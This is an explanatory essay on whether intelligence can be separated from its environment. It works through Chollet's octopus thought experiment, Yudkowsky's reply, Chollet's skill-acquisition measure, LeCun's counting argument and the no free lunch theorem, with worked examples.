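# Is intelligence separable from its environment? Moving a learner to a very different world as a test of generality

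## Placing a mind in another world: the thought experiment and its terms

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether intelligence is a property of a brain alone or of a brain together with its body and surroundings. AI researchers now disagree about the same question for computer programs. A common thought experiment is to imagine a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. Would it learn to use its eight arms, and would it survive more than a few days? The AI researcher François Chollet raised this case in a 2017 essay to argue that no intelligence is truly general. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

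The octopus case is a transfer test, a real or imagined test that moves a mind into a different environment to see how well it copes. Other versions put a person in a universe with different physical laws, or give an AI system a game unlike anything in its training. These are different experiments, though people often treat them as one, and a result in one may have no bearing on another.

### Learner and trained system

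A learner is a system that can learn but has not yet learned anything, such as a newborn's brain. In AI, the learner is a neural network design together with its training algorithm, the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to fit data. A trained system is what the learner becomes after experience, such as an adult or the finished model behind a chatbot.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes the same distinction in different terms. His "intelligent system" is the learner, and it produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of what the learner can do at that moment. During training, the skill program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and some feedback, and the learner uses the feedback to write a better program. During evaluation, the last skill program runs without the learner.

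The distinction matters because skill is poor evidence of the ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have been able to learn it, and could presumably have learned many other things. But a chess program can play well without being able to learn, since its programmers may have done all the learning. In Chollet's terms, people who credit the program with intelligence confuse a process with the artifact it produced.

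An adult moved to another world can still learn, whereas most AI agents learn only during their training phase, as Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. However, a trained language model can pick up a rule from examples in its input and apply it without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. Such a model would therefore have some capacity to learn in a strange world, though of a different kind from an adult's.

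### Environment, training context and prior

The environment is everything the learner senses and acts on. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard formal picture in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). An agent observes the state of its world, *s*, and chooses an action, *a*. The environment answers with a reward, *r*, and a new state, *s′*. One function describes how that world works:

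*p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*)

The function *p* gives the probability of getting state *s′* and reward *r* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Moving an agent to another world means replacing *p*, and often the lists of possible states and actions too.

Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By that rule, an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs belong to its environment, as a robot's motors do. Putting a human brain in an octopus's body would therefore change its environment, just as moving it to another planet would. So would a childhood without other people, because companions and their culture are also outside the brain.

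Calling the body part of the environment is a convention about words and does not settle the dispute. Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn in different places for different purposes. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists "intelligence is all in the brain" among the fallacies of AI research. Someone who agrees with her can still use the convention, but would add that intelligence belongs to the agent and environment together.

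A system's training context is the particular environment or data it learned from. For an adult, this includes a childhood in one place, with one first language and certain teachers. For a language model, it is the text its developers trained it on.

A prior is what a learner assumes or favours before it has seen any evidence. Chollet describes several kinds of human priors. Some concern the body, such as a newborn's grasp or the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. Others govern learning itself, such as an expectation that events have causes. Another kind, core knowledge, is the small set of expectations about objects, agents, number and space that people seem to have from infancy. The grasp reflex would make no sense in an octopus's body, but objects, number and space would be much the same, which is part of why the answer to the thought experiment is not obvious.

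The priors of an AI learner are harder to see. Researchers look for them by training networks from scratch on "impossible" languages, distorted versions of real ones that break the patterns of human grammar. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) did this with the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The network's final prediction error was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an unnatural rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed text, so it seemed to favour the natural language. But *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested many other distortions and languages and found that GPT-2 failed to separate the possible from the impossible. According to *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), the languages that are hard for networks are simply more complex or more random. In *Scaling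 Makes It Possible* (2026), larger models were less sensitive to altered structure, as long as the text kept its meaning. These results fit a prior for predictable sequences better than a prior for human grammar.

Some priors give the learner a head start that later experience can override, while others are limits that no amount of experience removes. The octopus case depends heavily on which kind governs the human brain's control of its limbs. As Yudkowsky says in his reply, that is an empirical question.

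### How transfer tests differ

Transfer tests vary in what moves, in what changes around it, and in what the tester counts as success.

| Test | What moves | What changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn human brain in an octopus | Learner | Body, senses, companions | Survival, then learning |
| Astronaut on the Moon | Trained system | Gravity, air, landscape | Continued competence |
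| Adult in a universe with other laws | Trained system | Physical laws | Survival, discovery of the laws |
| Network trained from scratch on artificial data | Learner | Everything | Learning |
| Finished model in an unfamiliar game | Trained system | Rules and goals | Learning |
| Network trained only on text from before a chosen date | Learner | Date, and so the culture | Discovery of later ideas |
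| Finished model in situations unlike its training | Trained system | Companions, tasks | Unchanged behaviour |

The choice of success measure can decide the result. Survival is a harsh standard, because a brain might be learning its new body quickly and still get eaten on the second day. Chollet would instead measure skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns its priors and experience into new skills. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, prefer to drop the notion of intelligence and measure generality as average performance:

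*E*(*M*) = the expected value of *f*(*M*, *t*), for tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

Here *f*(*M*, *t*) is the score of model *M* on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is how often each task comes up. This measure is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how the model acquired its skill, and the result depends on the choice of *Q*. If most of the tasks in *Q* involve catching crabs under rocks, the octopus counts as more general than the human.

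Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) split in much the same way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) separates definitions that require a system to be able to learn tasks from those that require it to be able to do them already. The first kind describes a learner (or an adult who is still learning), and the second a trained system.

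A fair test also has to be new to whoever built the learner. Chollet uses the term developer-aware generalisation for handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Without that condition, developers can prepare a model for a game it has never played, and the credit for its success belongs to them. For the human brain, evolution takes the place of the developer. Human brains did not evolve to control eight arms, so the octopus case is stricter in this respect than many AI benchmarks.

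### What "separable" can mean

Someone who says that intelligence is separable from its environment could be making any of three claims.

The most extreme view is that intelligence needs no environment at all. Hardly anyone believes this. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major technical figure in his field who did. Mitchell criticises a less extreme view, that a machine could reach human-level intelligence without a body. A machine without a body can still have an environment, since a program that learns from text has the text as its environment.

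A more serious claim is that one learner can learn in many different environments. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended a strong form of this claim in a December 2025 exchange reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He wrote that brains and large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, reply that with finite time and memory people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both statements could be true, and the practical disagreement is over how many of the worlds worth caring about fall within that fraction.

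The remaining claim is about trained systems: abilities learned in one environment carry over to another. This can be false even if the claim about learners is true. A single training algorithm might produce an excellent chess network and an excellent Go network, neither of which can play the other's game. The claim about trained systems could also be true where the claim about learners is false. Astronauts worked on the Moon with abilities they had acquired on Earth, but their success doesn't show how a brain would develop if it had only ever experienced the Moon.

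### The AI counterpart of the newborn brain

To repeat the octopus experiment with an AI system, one would have to discard the trained model, keep the learner (the network design and training algorithm), and train it from scratch on data from an alien world.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Their world is a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small network with random weights works out each cell's next state from the cell and its immediate neighbours. Each sequence of grids has its own random network, and so in effect its own physics. The researchers trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, from scratch to predict how the grids change, which pushes it to infer each world's rule from the steps it has already seen. *Structural priors for data-efficient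 language learning* (2026) used a similar first stage of training with a wider choice of worlds, including music and protein sequences.

Lee and colleagues then trained the network on human text. After 164 million tokens of grid data (tokens are the small units into which models divide their input), it had up to 6% lower perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on text than a network that skipped the grid stage. It also learned up to 1.6 times faster. The network seems to have carried an ability from one world to another.

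The gain was fragile. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced an improvement of 5.4%, then closed the gap by changing the spread of some weights' random starting values. With well-chosen starting values, training on the grids still helped networks that went on to read only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The networks also forgot what they had learned about the grids as they trained on text. So the same learner could learn in both worlds, but what it learned in the first helped little in the second once text was plentiful.

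Even this only approximates the thought experiment. The network observes its world but cannot act in it. Human culture also influences the learner from the start, because engineers choose network designs and starting values that work well on human text, much as evolution shaped the newborn brain for life on land.

Giving a finished model an unfamiliar game, as the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 does, is closer to sending an adult abroad. The adult arrives with a language, some arithmetic and the habit of trying things to see what happens, and the model arrives with whatever it absorbed from human writing. If either does well, the learner and its upbringing both contributed, and we can't tell from the result alone how much each did. The same problem affects Yudkowsky's suggestion that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, since those people would already be educated adults.

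There are three main views of what transfer tests can show. The first is that intelligence belongs to a brain, a body and a setting together, which is close to the hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that generally intelligent agents must have bodies. The second is that a learner can be general in any world orderly enough to learn from. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) leans toward this view, since it declines to tie intelligence in general to a particular kind of body. The third is that such tests, whatever their results, reveal little about AI systems that learned from human culture and will work among people.

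## The view that intelligence cannot be separated from its setting

Chollet described the octopus case in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay against a well-known forecast about AI. In the forecast, a program slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better program, which designs a better one still, and machines soon leave human intelligence far behind. Chollet thought the forecast rested on a mistake about what intelligence is. In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, Chollet describes the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the surroundings, other people and culture. He calls intelligence "situational" and says that improving the brain alone could not raise it indefinitely, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory.

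He made the same point in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He said that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of the brain in isolation, like the height of a building. He thinks intelligence emerges when a brain, a body and an environment interact, and that a brain without a suitable problem has only "potential intelligence". If Einstein had never come across the right problem at the right time, he might have remained a patent clerk, and nobody would have known what he could do.

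Someone can accept much of this view and still expect rapid progress. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that people who changed history usually needed more than intelligence. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. The setting can improve along with the brain. The dispute about whether to expect rapid progress is therefore partly separate from the dispute about what intelligence is, and only the second matters for transfer tests.

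### The octopus argument

Chollet put the octopus case as three questions, but the lines that follow them suggest his answer. The human brain, he wrote, has "hardcoded conceptions" of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and it needs them to start taking control of the human body. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A newborn human brain has built-in expectations about the body it will control.
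2. It cannot gain control of a body that does not fit those expectations.
3. An octopus's body does not fit them.
4. A brain that cannot control its body cannot gather the experience from which its other abilities develop.
5. So a newborn human brain would not become intelligent in an octopus's body.
6. Every other learner depends on its own body and surroundings in a similar way.
7. So no learner is intelligent independently of its setting.

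The first four steps are empirical. Newborns have reflexes that suit a human body, and an octopus has no hands or neck, although it has eyes, a mouth and limbs that can grip. The doubtful claim is that the brain could not control a body that breaks its expectations. Chollet wrote only that the brain needs its expectations to start controlling a *human* body. A reflex that helps a baby in its first weeks might be useless in an octopus, or even get in the way, but the brain might still learn by other means, more slowly.

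In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky compares the possibilities to two ways of predicting a biased coin. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. The other starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so it also begins at 73%, but it updates with each flip. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the first predictor never improves, while the second's estimate falls to about 13% after a thousand flips and below 8% after ten thousand. The human motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, could resemble either predictor, and experiments on brains with altered senses and bodies give some evidence about which.

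It is also unclear how much control a brain needs before it can learn. A baby learns from its first movements even though they are clumsy. Chollet's last question asks whether the brain would survive more than a few days, but this is a poor test of whether it could learn, because a human newborn left alone on land in its own body wouldn't survive long either. Since octopus hatchlings get no parental care, the thought experiment removes the parents as well as the human body, and death within a week could result from losing either.

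Even if a human brain could not control an octopus's body at all, it would take further support to conclude that no learner could. Human brains did not evolve to control octopus bodies. Yudkowsky suggests that if our ancestors had sometimes been born into random bodies, we would probably have brains that could adapt to them, and that engineers might train a controller on many randomly generated bodies until it could quickly learn a new one. He also points out that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, it would still depend on experience, but this would matter little in practice.

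The octopus argument gives good reason to think that a human brain starts out adapted to a human body, but much less reason to think that a learner *must* be adapted to one kind of body.

### Ability stored in civilisation

Chollet also argued that human intelligence depends on culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he wrote, would probably have spoken a single language with fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learned to read, and would have met few intellectual challenges. He also cited children who grew up without human company and, by his account, never developed human intelligence. He concluded that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science.

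Human brains have probably changed little in 10,000 years, yet some people now design aircraft, so nearly all of that difference must come from the setting. But because this comparison holds the brain constant, it can't show how much the brain matters. That requires comparing different brains in the same setting. Yudkowsky makes this point with chimpanzees, which also belong to a larger system of bodies, companions and surroundings, yet humans became much more capable than they are.

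Yudkowsky also questions what dependence on culture shows, since a learner can need something from its environment without getting most of its ability there. Human children have always grown up around other people, so they were under no evolutionary pressure to be able to do without company. Similarly, the visual cortex needs light in infancy to develop properly, but he thinks it also contains a great deal of inherited structure for seeing.

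Yudkowsky's best evidence against the argument from civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became far better than any human at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. It needed none of the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations. But it still depended on an unusually convenient environment, because Go is a small world with exact rules, in which a computer can play enormous numbers of games and always learn who won. When Chollet wrote his 2019 paper, he knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games.

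Yudkowsky's other example is weaker. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online with advice from four chess masters. This shows that large groups can be inefficient. But Kasparov had studied chess since childhood, so he also relied on a good deal of knowledge accumulated by his civilisation.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) apply the civilisation argument to machines in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggesting that AGI may arrive as societies of agents with abilities that no single model has. If they are right, a single model would be the wrong subject for a transfer test, much as a lone engineer on a desert island is a poor test of what engineers can build. A whole society of agents could still take a transfer test, though. Chollet accepts that groups of people with tools are more general than individuals,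 but insists that they remain far from universal.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The 2017 essay did not explain how to compare one intelligence with another. If ability always depends on the setting, a high score may be due more to a favorable setting than to a good learner. To address this, Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring how much skill a learner gains from the prior knowledge and experience it has been given.

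Chollet's example of misleading skill is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players below championship level had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet argues that with unlimited training data, even a crude system can reach almost any level of skill by storing a good response to every situation and looking up the nearest match. Developers can get the same result by programming the knowledge in.

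His measure therefore divides by both. In simplified notation, the intelligence of a learner over a chosen set of tasks is:

*I* = the average over tasks of *v* × *G* / (*P* + *E*)

Here *v* is the value the tester places on reaching the required skill level at the task, *G* is how hard the task is to generalise to, *P* is how much information about the task the learner's priors already contain, and *E* is how much relevant experience the learner receives. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, and those in which the learner fails to reach the required skill level contribute nothing.

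Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let *H*(*S*) be its length. Let *L* be the learner before training, and let *H*(*S* | *L*) be the length of the shortest program that can produce *S* when it has *L* to work from. Then:

*P* = (*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *L*)) / *H*(*S*)

If the solution is 1,000 bits long and the learner's built-in structure reduces what is missing to 800 bits, then *P* is 0.2. Experience is calculated similarly, by adding up the information about the solution that the learner could have extracted from the new data at each step of training. If a slow learner has to receive the same information several times, that information is counted each time.

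Generalisation difficulty, *G*, is the fraction of the solution still missing when the learner's initial state is combined with the shortest program that would have done best in training. It is high when the simplest rule that fits the training data works poorly on new cases. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next point is −0.1 and the answer is "true", that rule fails. A longer program gets the answer right by storing both points and copying the label of the nearest one.

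Suppose two learners each have priors of 0.2 and face a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. The first reaches the required skill after 0.6 units of experience, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. The second must see everything three times, so it needs 1.8 units and scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. The finished programs may be equally good at the task, but by this measure the first learner is two and a half times as intelligent as the second.

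In practice nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Chollet admits that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to allow such comparisons. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume core knowledge, such as objects and counting, but no language or schooling.

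Systems with similar scores on such a test can still differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports a difference of more than a thousandfold, though it compared running costs, whereas Chollet's formula is based on information. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic worry that a benchmark like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet himself offers his definition only as a useful one for research and says others may be equally valid.

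### How much the measure separates

The measure seems to allow a limited kind of separability. It assigns a number to the learner after adjusting for what the learner started with and what it went through. Two learners with different histories can have the same score, and a learner can be highly efficient without yet having much skill. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". A conversion ratio is a property of whatever does the converting, just as an engine's efficiency is a property of the engine even though it can't be measured without fuel.

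Chollet's measure of intelligence depends on a scope that the tester chooses, meaning a set of tasks and a value for each. Chollet says this choice is subjective, and that a fair comparison requires two systems able to learn the same tasks to the same level. The formula does not guarantee that the better learner on human tasks would also be better on octopus tasks. So his measure separates intelligence from a learner's history and level of skill, but not from the range of tasks that the tester cares about.

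Chollet makes a further concession in how he treats the body. The octopus argument depends on inborn expectations about hands, mouth and eyes. In the 2019 paper, he sets such bodily priors aside as too specific to be of interest, unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. He wants to control for core knowledge priors but not for built-in learning strategies, because he says those *are* intelligence. On this account, a human brain that failed in an octopus's body might have failed because of something that isn't part of its intelligence.

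The original view remains only as the claim that human intelligence has a narrow scope. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and people good at one of these tend to be good at the others. Human bodies can also do many things that evolution did not prepare them for, such as skydiving and basketball. Yet they would fail almost everywhere in the universe, including on the surface of Venus and in the atmosphere of Jupiter. He thinks human minds are general in the same limited way.

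His most telling example compares two route puzzles. When people see a small number of points on a page and have to find the shortest tour through all of them, they come close to the best answer very quickly. When they have to find the longest tour instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. The two tasks look almost the same, but only the first resembles finding one's way around. People are also good at two-dimensional navigation and shape-packing puzzles, worse at three-dimensional ones, and effectively unable to do them in four dimensions.

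These results come from people who have spent their lives in a three-dimensional world where short routes save effort, so they show specialisation in systems that are already trained. Chollet attributes much of this specialisation to brain mechanisms that evolved for navigation, which would make it a limit of the learner too, but tests on adults can't separate inheritance from a lifetime of practice. A child who had grown up in a four-dimensional world might do better, or might never learn to find their way around it.

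### LeCun's counting argument

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and longtime AI researcher at Meta, goes further than Chollet and objects to calling human intelligence general at all. He explains why in an undated interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, using the optic nerve as his example.

The nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. Suppose that each is either on or off at a given moment. The brain could then receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is present, gives one answer for every pattern. The number of possible tasks is therefore:

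2^(2^1,000,000)

A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits to describe, and brains of this size can represent at most this many different functions:

2^(3.2 × 10^15)

The two numbers are easier to compare by their exponents, which have 16 digits for the brain and 301,030 digits for the possible tasks. The share of visual tasks that a brain could perform is practically zero, and LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

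The arithmetic is correct, but any finite machine would fail the same test. A brain with 3.2 × 10^15 bits can represent any possible function of only about 51 yes-or-no inputs. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could manage about 265 inputs, roughly the number of pixels in a 16-by-16 black-and-white image. If failing this test makes a system specialised, then calling humans specialised doesn't distinguish them from any other finite machine.

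The argument also treats all the functions as equally important. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list its answer for every possible image. Such a function can't be learned from examples, because the answers so far wouldn't help predict the next one. Nor could a person see every image, since ten new ones every second for 80 years would come to about 25 billion, a tiny fraction of the list. In an orderly world, the tasks worth learning have some regularity, such as similar images usually having the same answer. The counting argument doesn't show that such a world ever requires the functions that a brain lacks. The no free lunch theorem, which Chollet cited in 2017, has the same weakness when people use it this way.

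LeCun answers part of this by arguing that we think we are general because we can't imagine the tasks that are beyond us. His example is a gas, which we describe by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, while treating the motion of its individual molecules as mere heat. That motion may have some strong structure that we are "not wired to perceive". This is possible, but he doesn't identify any such structure. People have also used instruments and equations to find many patterns that their senses can't detect, so what they can learn isn't necessarily limited to what they can perceive.

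Another of LeCun's thought experiments is more persuasive. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that permanently connected each fibre to a random place in the brain. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, which is useful because neighbouring points in the world usually belong together. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart in the brain.

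Here the world is as orderly as before, and no information has been lost. A complete list of where each fibre goes would take about 18.5 million bits, far fewer than the brain's 3.2 × 10^15. An artificial network that connected every input to every cell in its first layer, with no built-in preference for neighbours, could learn from scrambled images as well as from normal ones. If the child did fail, that would show that the human brain relies on an assumption about space that some orderly inputs break. This is a stronger argument for specialisation than the count of functions, but it rests on a prediction about an operation that LeCun only imagined.

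### General or universal

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", according to The Decoder. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. But he held that brains are still extremely general because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

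This reply proves less than it seems to. An old home computer would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, yet it learns nothing by itself. A transfer test measures whether a learner can find the right program from experience, which is different from being able to run any program. Almost any programmable computer passes the Turing-machine standard, so that standard is too lenient even if LeCun's is so strict that every finite machine fails it.

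In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues answered Hassabis. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say humans have neither ability. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and think it would matter little if it were, because people have limited time, memory and attention.

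Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, but ordinary computers now play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is not especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun had explained on the podcast that people are limited at chess because it rewards searching a huge number of possible moves, and they don't have the memory or speed for it. Hassabis found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

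Chess is an odd example of a limit on what people can learn. Almost anyone can learn to play, and Carlsen learned to play extremely well, so the game is within human range even though humans don't play it as well as possible. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system's failures on seemingly obvious tasks do not, on their own, show that it lacks general intelligence, and the same should apply to people. The example also fits badly with Chollet's argument from civilisation. If human intelligence includes the tools that people build, humans are superb at chess, because they built the programs that beat Carlsen. One can call humans bad at chess only by judging the brain apart from its tools, which Chollet rejects.

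Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but reject his use of the word "general" and his view that human intelligence should be the yardstick.

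They expect specialists to win because resources are finite. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, and training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. They point to AlphaFold, which made great progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that problem. But they accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so the case for specialists is strongest where tasks have little in common. LeCun (2026) likewise describes today's best protein models as specialised, but hopes that later ones will be more generic and make a wider range of predictions.

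The new goal also affects the counting argument. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the goal to tasks with "utility" to rule out an endless supply of useless ones, but they leave the meaning of utility open. Almost all the functions that LeCun counted would presumably fall outside that restriction. If so, a brain should be judged by how many useful functions it can learn and how fast, not by the tiny share of all functions it can represent.

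## The view that one learner can cope with any orderly world

In his 2017 essay, Chollet also made the mathematical argument that the no free lunch theorem shows there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky clearly states the opposing view, that a single learner can do well in any world with enough order to learn from.

### The no free lunch theorem

If every possible problem is equally likely, then all methods of predicting cases that a learner has not yet seen do equally well on average, and none can beat random guessing (*Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). David Wolpert published the first version of this theorem for learning in 1996.

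Three flips of a coin are enough to show why. There are eight possible sequences:

HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT, THH, THT, TTH, TTT

If all eight sequences of three coin flips are equally likely and the first two flips are heads, only HHH and HHT remain. They are still equally likely, so the two heads are no evidence about the third flip. A forecaster who always expects the third flip to match the second will be right for HHH, HTT, THH and TTT, while one who always expects a change will be right for the other four. No other rule can do better, because every pair of opening flips leaves one sequence that ends in heads and one that ends in tails.

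Longer sequences don't help a learner who starts by treating all sequences as equally likely. Yudkowsky points out that after seeing a thousand heads in a row, such a learner would still put the chance of another at 50%. The assumption amounts to certainty that the past has no bearing on the future, though it looks like a modest admission of ignorance.

He replies to Chollet that we don't live in such a world. Like LeCun's count of functions, the theorem gives each patternless case the same weight as each orderly one, and vastly more cases are patternless. One way to count them is by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of 0s and 1s. At most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, and at most one in about 6 × 10^29 has a program at least 100 bits shorter. Records of real things are more compressible. In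 *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables, and most sets of labels shrank far below the size of random ones.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives a small example in which the no-free-lunch theorem holds and learning still works. With seven yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^128 possible functions. A network does no better than chance on average across all of them. It does better than chance on the simple functions, but this gain is offset by an equal loss on functions that nobody is likely to need.

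The theorem also has a version for search, where the aim is to find the best option among many. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average when every problem in a set is equally likely. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that if it contains a landscape with one smooth hill, it must also contain every scrambled version of that landscape. They think the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

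### What kind of order

This defeats Chollet's use of the theorem, but it doesn't establish that one learner suits every orderly world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns that showing the real world to be orderly does not, on its own, justify any particular method. A method's expected performance is

the sum, over all problems *f*, of *P*(*f*) × (performance on *f*)

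where *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*. A method does well if it is good at the problems that are likely to come up. Imagine a world in which HHT and TTH are the only sequences that ever occur. It is perfectly orderly, and the forecaster who expects the third flip to match the second is wrong every time.

Wolpert gives the example of two scientists who test the same learning methods on held-out data. One keeps the method that did best, and the other keeps the one that did worst. Over all possible problems, they do equally well. Since nobody would copy the second scientist, Wolpert infers that everyone must be relying on some prior about the world, though it is very hard to write down. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proposes giving simple hypotheses more weight. Wolpert replies that this also assumes a prior, and is consistent with the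 theorem.

Yudkowsky calls some problems more general than others only relative to the orderly universe we live in, so he doesn't claim that a learner can do without a prior. The question for a transfer test is therefore whether the new world has the kind of order that the learner's prior favours. We can't use the theorem to settle that for the octopus, whose world has the same physics as ours.

### One coin, three predictors

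Yudkowsky's main illustration uses Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. The rule assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is:

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3.

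Over three flips, the rule gives HHH and TTT a probability of 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each. After two heads, HHH is three times as likely as HHT, so the rule gives a third head a probability of 3/4. It can learn because it gives some sequences more probability than others, and it will predict poorly if the coin alternates.

The two predictors that Yudkowsky compares with the motor cortex now need only a brief reminder. The fixed predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, while the primed learner uses Laplace's rule but starts with 72 imaginary heads and 26 imaginary tails. A fresh learner, which uses the rule with no head start, makes a useful third. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, and heads come up at exactly that rate, their predictions are:

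| Flips seen | Fresh learner | Primed learner | Fixed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

After 1,000 flips, for example, the primed learner has 72 imaginary heads and 70 real ones, so its prediction is (142 + 1) / (1,098 + 2) = 0.13. Its prior slows it down, but the 98 imaginary flips matter less as the real ones accumulate. The fixed predictor cannot adjust because it in effect gives every bias other than 0.73 a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero.

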